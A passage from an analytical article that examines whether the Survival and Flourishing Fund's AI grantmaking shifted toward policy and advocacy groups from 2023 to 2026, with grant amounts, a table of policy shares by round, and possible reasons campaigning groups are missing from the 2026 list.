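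The former employee gives a fuller explanation and partly blames the center, which had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early after disagreements about direction. People familiar with the funders said these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, so the former employee gave them more weight. The former employee still thinks donors set the bar for advocacy too high, but makes an exception for SFF, which "made multiple bets on CAIP and other advocacy organizations", and is deeply grateful for its support.

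Two readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other causes. One, who worked in government relations, thought press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors might have scared some away. The other noted that many large donors have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do, which could discourage them from funding anyone trying to slow those companies down. This reader was not confident in the theory, and Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in the AI company Anthropic and still paid for the center's lobbying.

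The Center for AI Policy shut down in 2025. In its last normal week, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the staff finished estimating what the center's model bill would cost companies and the government. A former employee compiled the center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

### Pollsters, think tanks and the 2026 list

The AI Policy Institute tries to influence the same legislators indirectly, by commissioning polls on what voters think of AI and its regulation. Such polling is not in itself lobbying, so charitable money can pay for it. SFF recommended $142,000 for the institute, all of it from the Freedom Track, through the Hack Foundation, a charity that handles money for other projects. In 2025, SFF recommended more than eleven times as much.

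Among the institutes, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience got by far the largest recommendation, $1,083,000, of which $1,037,000 came from the Main Track. The Centre is a British think tank that advises officials and works on AI, biological threats and how governments prepare for extreme risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calculated that the Centre would have received another $370,000 if the round had been $10 million larger. The money was to go through Founders Pledge, a route the Center for AI Policy could not use because the charity keeps 501(c)(4) groups out of its own AI recommendations.

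The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 13 of the 25 organizations among its 2026 grantees, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Ten of the 13 are policy institutes and three work on law or standards. None of the five campaigning groups is on the list.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund required nonprofits in the 2026 round to be charities or to be hosted by one, which may have kept out the Action Fund. That requirement does not explain the absence of the AI Policy Institute, which already had a charity to receive its money. The 2026 list still includes a campaign group, PauseAI Global, which takes its grants through a Dutch foundation. The missing groups may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere. Of the five, only the Center for AI Policy is known to have closed.

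In 2024, three of the smaller organizations received SFF's money through other groups: Legal Safety Lab through Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy through the research group Rethink Priorities, and CeSIA through EffiSciences, a French association. By 2026, all three were receiving SFF's grants through their own legal entities.

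## Did SFF move toward policy in 2024?

A larger share of the recommended money went to policy and advocacy groups in 2024, but the increase began in 2023 and didn't last. These groups got 5% of the money recommended in the first half of 2023, 27% in the second half and 38% in 2024. Their share then fell to 32% in 2025 and 19% in 2026. Neither SFF nor Tallinn announced a move toward policy in 2024.

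### What Tallinn and SFF said

The 2024 call for applications offered Tallinn's philanthropic priorities as guidance, which included several restrictions on AI development: data-center certification, speed limits, liability laws, labeling requirements, veto committees and a global off-switch. Most of these would need governments to act, so a donor who wants them has good reason to pay for policy work. But the list probably predates the round, since Tallinn later agreed that it was more than a year old and needed updating. It is evidence that he wanted AI regulated, but not that this was new in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also leaves its assessors free to support work outside his priorities.

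In April 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported that his donations had funded $51 million in grants to final recipients in 2024, plus $2 million for overhead and software. That completed the five-year commitment he had made in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020). For 2024 the commitment was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, or $42 million. The post doesn't mention policy. When a reader asked whether he had an endgame for his giving, Tallinn replied that he had no plan, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

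### Five rounds compared

The table below uses one definition of policy and advocacy for every round and counts only groups that work mainly on AI or other large-scale risks. For 2024, these are the 25 groups that received Speculation Grants and two that did not, Brown University's AI Governance Lab and the British legal group Foxglove.

The "broad" column adds borderline cases such as Palisade Research and the AI Futures Project. It also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which combines research with public communication, and groups that work on policy in other fields, such as the Charter Cities Institute and the Center for Election Science.

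| Round | Recommended | Policy and advocacy | Share | Broad share | Campaigning and lobbying only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | $20.1 million | $1.0 million | 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 2023, second half | $9.2 million | $2.5 million | 27% | 32% | 4% |
| 2024 | $19.0 million | $7.2 million | 38% | 49% | 11% |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | $10.9 million | 32% | 50% | 11% |
| 2026 | $63.1 million | $12.2 million | 19% | 27% | 2% |

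Including the borderline cases changes the size of the share a lot, but under either definition the share rises until 2024 and drops in 2026. The direction of change differs only in 2025, when three borderline organizations received unusually large recommendations: $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, $1,607,000 for MIRI and $1,133,000 for Palisade.

Starting the comparison in the first half of 2023 makes a shift easier to show. By the same rule, policy groups got 15% of the money in the first round of 2022 and 4% in the second. The 15% went to two organizations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Simon Institute. With so few policy groups in a round, one large recommendation could move the share by several points. Still, both 2022 shares were well below 27%.

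### Two complications in the 2023 figures

The second round of 2023 ran alongside Lightspeed Grants, a separate program with its own evaluators. At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published both sets of results in one table. The 27% figure excludes the $9.62 million that came through Lightspeed, about 19% of which went to policy and advocacy. The Lightspeed estimate is rougher because many of the entries are only short project titles. The policy and advocacy entries include $404,200 for AI safety litigation, $250,000 for a Campaign for Responsible AI, $20,000 for PauseAI and two projects seeking a moratorium on advanced AI. Combining the two programs lowers the policy share for the second half of 2023 from 27% to 23%.

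A change in funders also complicates the comparison. Tallinn was the only funder of the main 2024 round, but in late 2023 he shared the cost with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other powerful technologies. The institute's share was $1.55 million, and 90% of it was for three policy groups: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Only 14% of the money recommended from Tallinn in that S-Process round was for policy and advocacy, or 17% with Lightspeed included.

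Measured by Tallinn's money alone, the big increase came in 2024, when the share rose from 14% to 38%. Some of that increase probably replaced money from the institute, which was due to pay the three groups $1.39 million in 2023. In 2024 the round recommended $1.40 million from Tallinn for the same three. He may have valued them just as highly in 2023, when another donor was covering most of the cost.

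### The Initiative Committee

The Initiative Committee also makes grants from Tallinn's money outside the S-Process round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 28 of them for 2024, worth $16.61 million, nearly as much as the round itself.

The committee's policy grants included:

- $1,000,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund
- $400,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank
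- $300,000 for the AI Policy Institute
- $300,000 for the Center for AI Safety, for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls

These grants, plus $16,000 for a scholar of international AI governance, come to $2.02 million, or 12% of the total. The share would rise to 28% if it included three borderline recipients: the Collective Intelligence Project, the International Dialogues on AI Safety and an AI safety project at the media company HitRecord. The committee's largest grant was $4 million for a safe-AI program at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Lightcone Infrastructure got $1.72 million in general support, and the Signal Foundation, which supports the encrypted messaging app, got $1 million.

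These grants matter for individual groups. The Action Fund's $1,000,000 came on top of its $1,621,000 from the round, and the AI Policy Institute got more from the committee than from the round. But the grants weaken the case that Tallinn's giving as a whole turned toward policy. Adding them to the round lowers the policy share for 2024 from 38% to 26%. SFF also ran a $4.1 million round that year for hardware that could enforce limits on how AI chips are used, with Tallinn as one of three donors. Including that round lowers the share to 23%.

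The equivalent figure for 2023, covering both rounds and all of Lightspeed, is 14%. The comparison is imperfect because SFF's list has no Initiative Committee grants for 2023 and doesn't cover all of Tallinn's $51 million for 2024. But it suggests a rise of about nine percentage points from 2023 to 2024, much less than the 33 points between the first round of 2023 and the round of 2024.

### Why the share rose

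The policy share of SFF's recommendations rose from 23% in late 2023 to 32% in 2024 even without the Action Fund. The Action Fund's $1,120,000 Speculation Grant dominates the Speculation Grants to policy groups, but it has a much smaller effect on the 2024 round's recommendations.

The new tracks don't explain much either. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Main Track of 2024 was the old S-Process under a new name, and it gave 37% of its money to policy and advocacy groups. Without the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, the overall share would have been almost the same.

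A change in who applied is more plausible. In late 2023 the S-Process recommended money for 34 organizations, seven of which did policy or advocacy. In 2024, 27 of 80 did. Sixteen of those 27, including the Center for AI Policy and Encode Justice, don't appear under their own names among the grantees of 2022 or 2023. They received $2.19 million. Without them, policy's share of the money in 2024 would have been 30%, close to the previous round's 27%. This comparison is a little unfair because it excludes the newcomers in policy but not those in other fields. SFF also doesn't publish a full list of applicants, so the 16 may have applied before and been turned down.

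The Main Track's Recommenders changed too. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names four of the track's six Recommenders, none of whom was among the three named for it in 2024. The policy share of Main Track funding fell from 37% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. On the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz and Watson served in both years, it fell less, from 40% to 35%. One would expect this difference if Recommenders' preferences matter, but two tracks over two years are weak evidence, and the applicants also changed.

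Tallinn's weighting of the Recommenders and his final adjustments may also have mattered, but the published tables don't separate them from the Recommenders' choices.

### The 2025 round

Policy groups got more money in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share of the total. In the 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, more than for any other policy or advocacy group. Encode got $516,000, ten times its 2024 amount, including $504,000 from the Freedom Track. The Action Fund got $772,000, less than half its 2024 amount.

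Freedom Track recommendations totaled $13.99 million, against a planned maximum of $4 million. SFF noted that Recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the tracks had become less distinct. Some of the round's money was in matching pledges, which an organization can claim only by raising money elsewhere. Tallinn called these an experiment to encourage wider fundraising, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

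Speculators broadened their support for policy a year later than the Recommenders did. Policy groups' share of all Speculation Grant money fell from 38% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, but excluding each year's largest policy recipient, it rose from 19% to 27%. The largest in 2025 was the Secure AI Project, which works on legislation. Grants to Encode rose from $10,000 to $234,000, and grants to the AI Policy Institute rose from $10,000 to $200,000.

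### The 2026 round and the rules on advocacy

The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $14–28 million for the Main Round, but the final figure was more than twice the top of that range. Policy and advocacy groups got more dollars than in any earlier round in the table, but their share fell to 19%. Moskovitz's arrival as a second funder doesn't explain the drop, since these groups got 21% of his money and 18% of Tallinn's.

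Campaigning groups were much less likely than think tanks to reappear on the 2026 list. Five of the policy recipients in 2025 mainly campaigned or lobbied: the Action Fund, the AI Policy Institute, Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Center for Humane Technology. None of them is on the 2026 list, whereas 12 of the other 16 policy recipients are. Any one of the five might not have applied, but it is less likely that all five stayed away for unrelated reasons.

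Their absence explains only part of the lower share. If all five had received the same amounts as in 2025, policy and advocacy would have made up 24% of the 2026 round, well below the previous year's 32%. The rest of the drop came from faster growth in other fields. SFF recommended $3.68 million for Lightcone alone, including matching pledges.

Stein-Perlman, a Recommender in 2026, offers a possible reason for the missing campaigners. He wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF had recently tried some confusing eligibility policies, including ones "aimed at avoiding funding a large fraction of 'advocacy' projects". This could mean that SFF wanted to turn away many advocacy projects, or to stop advocacy from taking up too much of the round. He objected that the policies wasted evaluation time, created uncertainty and risked missing good grants.

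Another Recommender from the same round endorsed the post and added that SFF had asked for patience on one subject until it settled a final policy in September. That Recommender didn't name the subject, so it is unclear whether it was advocacy. Ashkie's reply corrected several of Stein-Perlman's factual claims but did not address this one, which is weak support for it at best.

The 2026 call for applications sets no limit on advocacy, and SFF has not made its reasons public. Its charity requirement can explain only some of the absences. The legal limits on lobbying by charities could be a motive for further rules, as could a wish for variety. In 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to diversify the organizations it supports. A general dislike of advocacy seems unlikely, because the climate round invites applications for "policy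 advocacy" and the animal welfare round for "legislative advocacy".

The rules, whatever they were, didn't exclude every AI campaign. The 2026 list shows $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, and $38,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI's German branch. PauseAI Global's total of $1,497,000 is nearly as much as the Action Fund's recommendation in 2024, and PauseAI's demands are more drastic than those of most groups that disappeared from the list.
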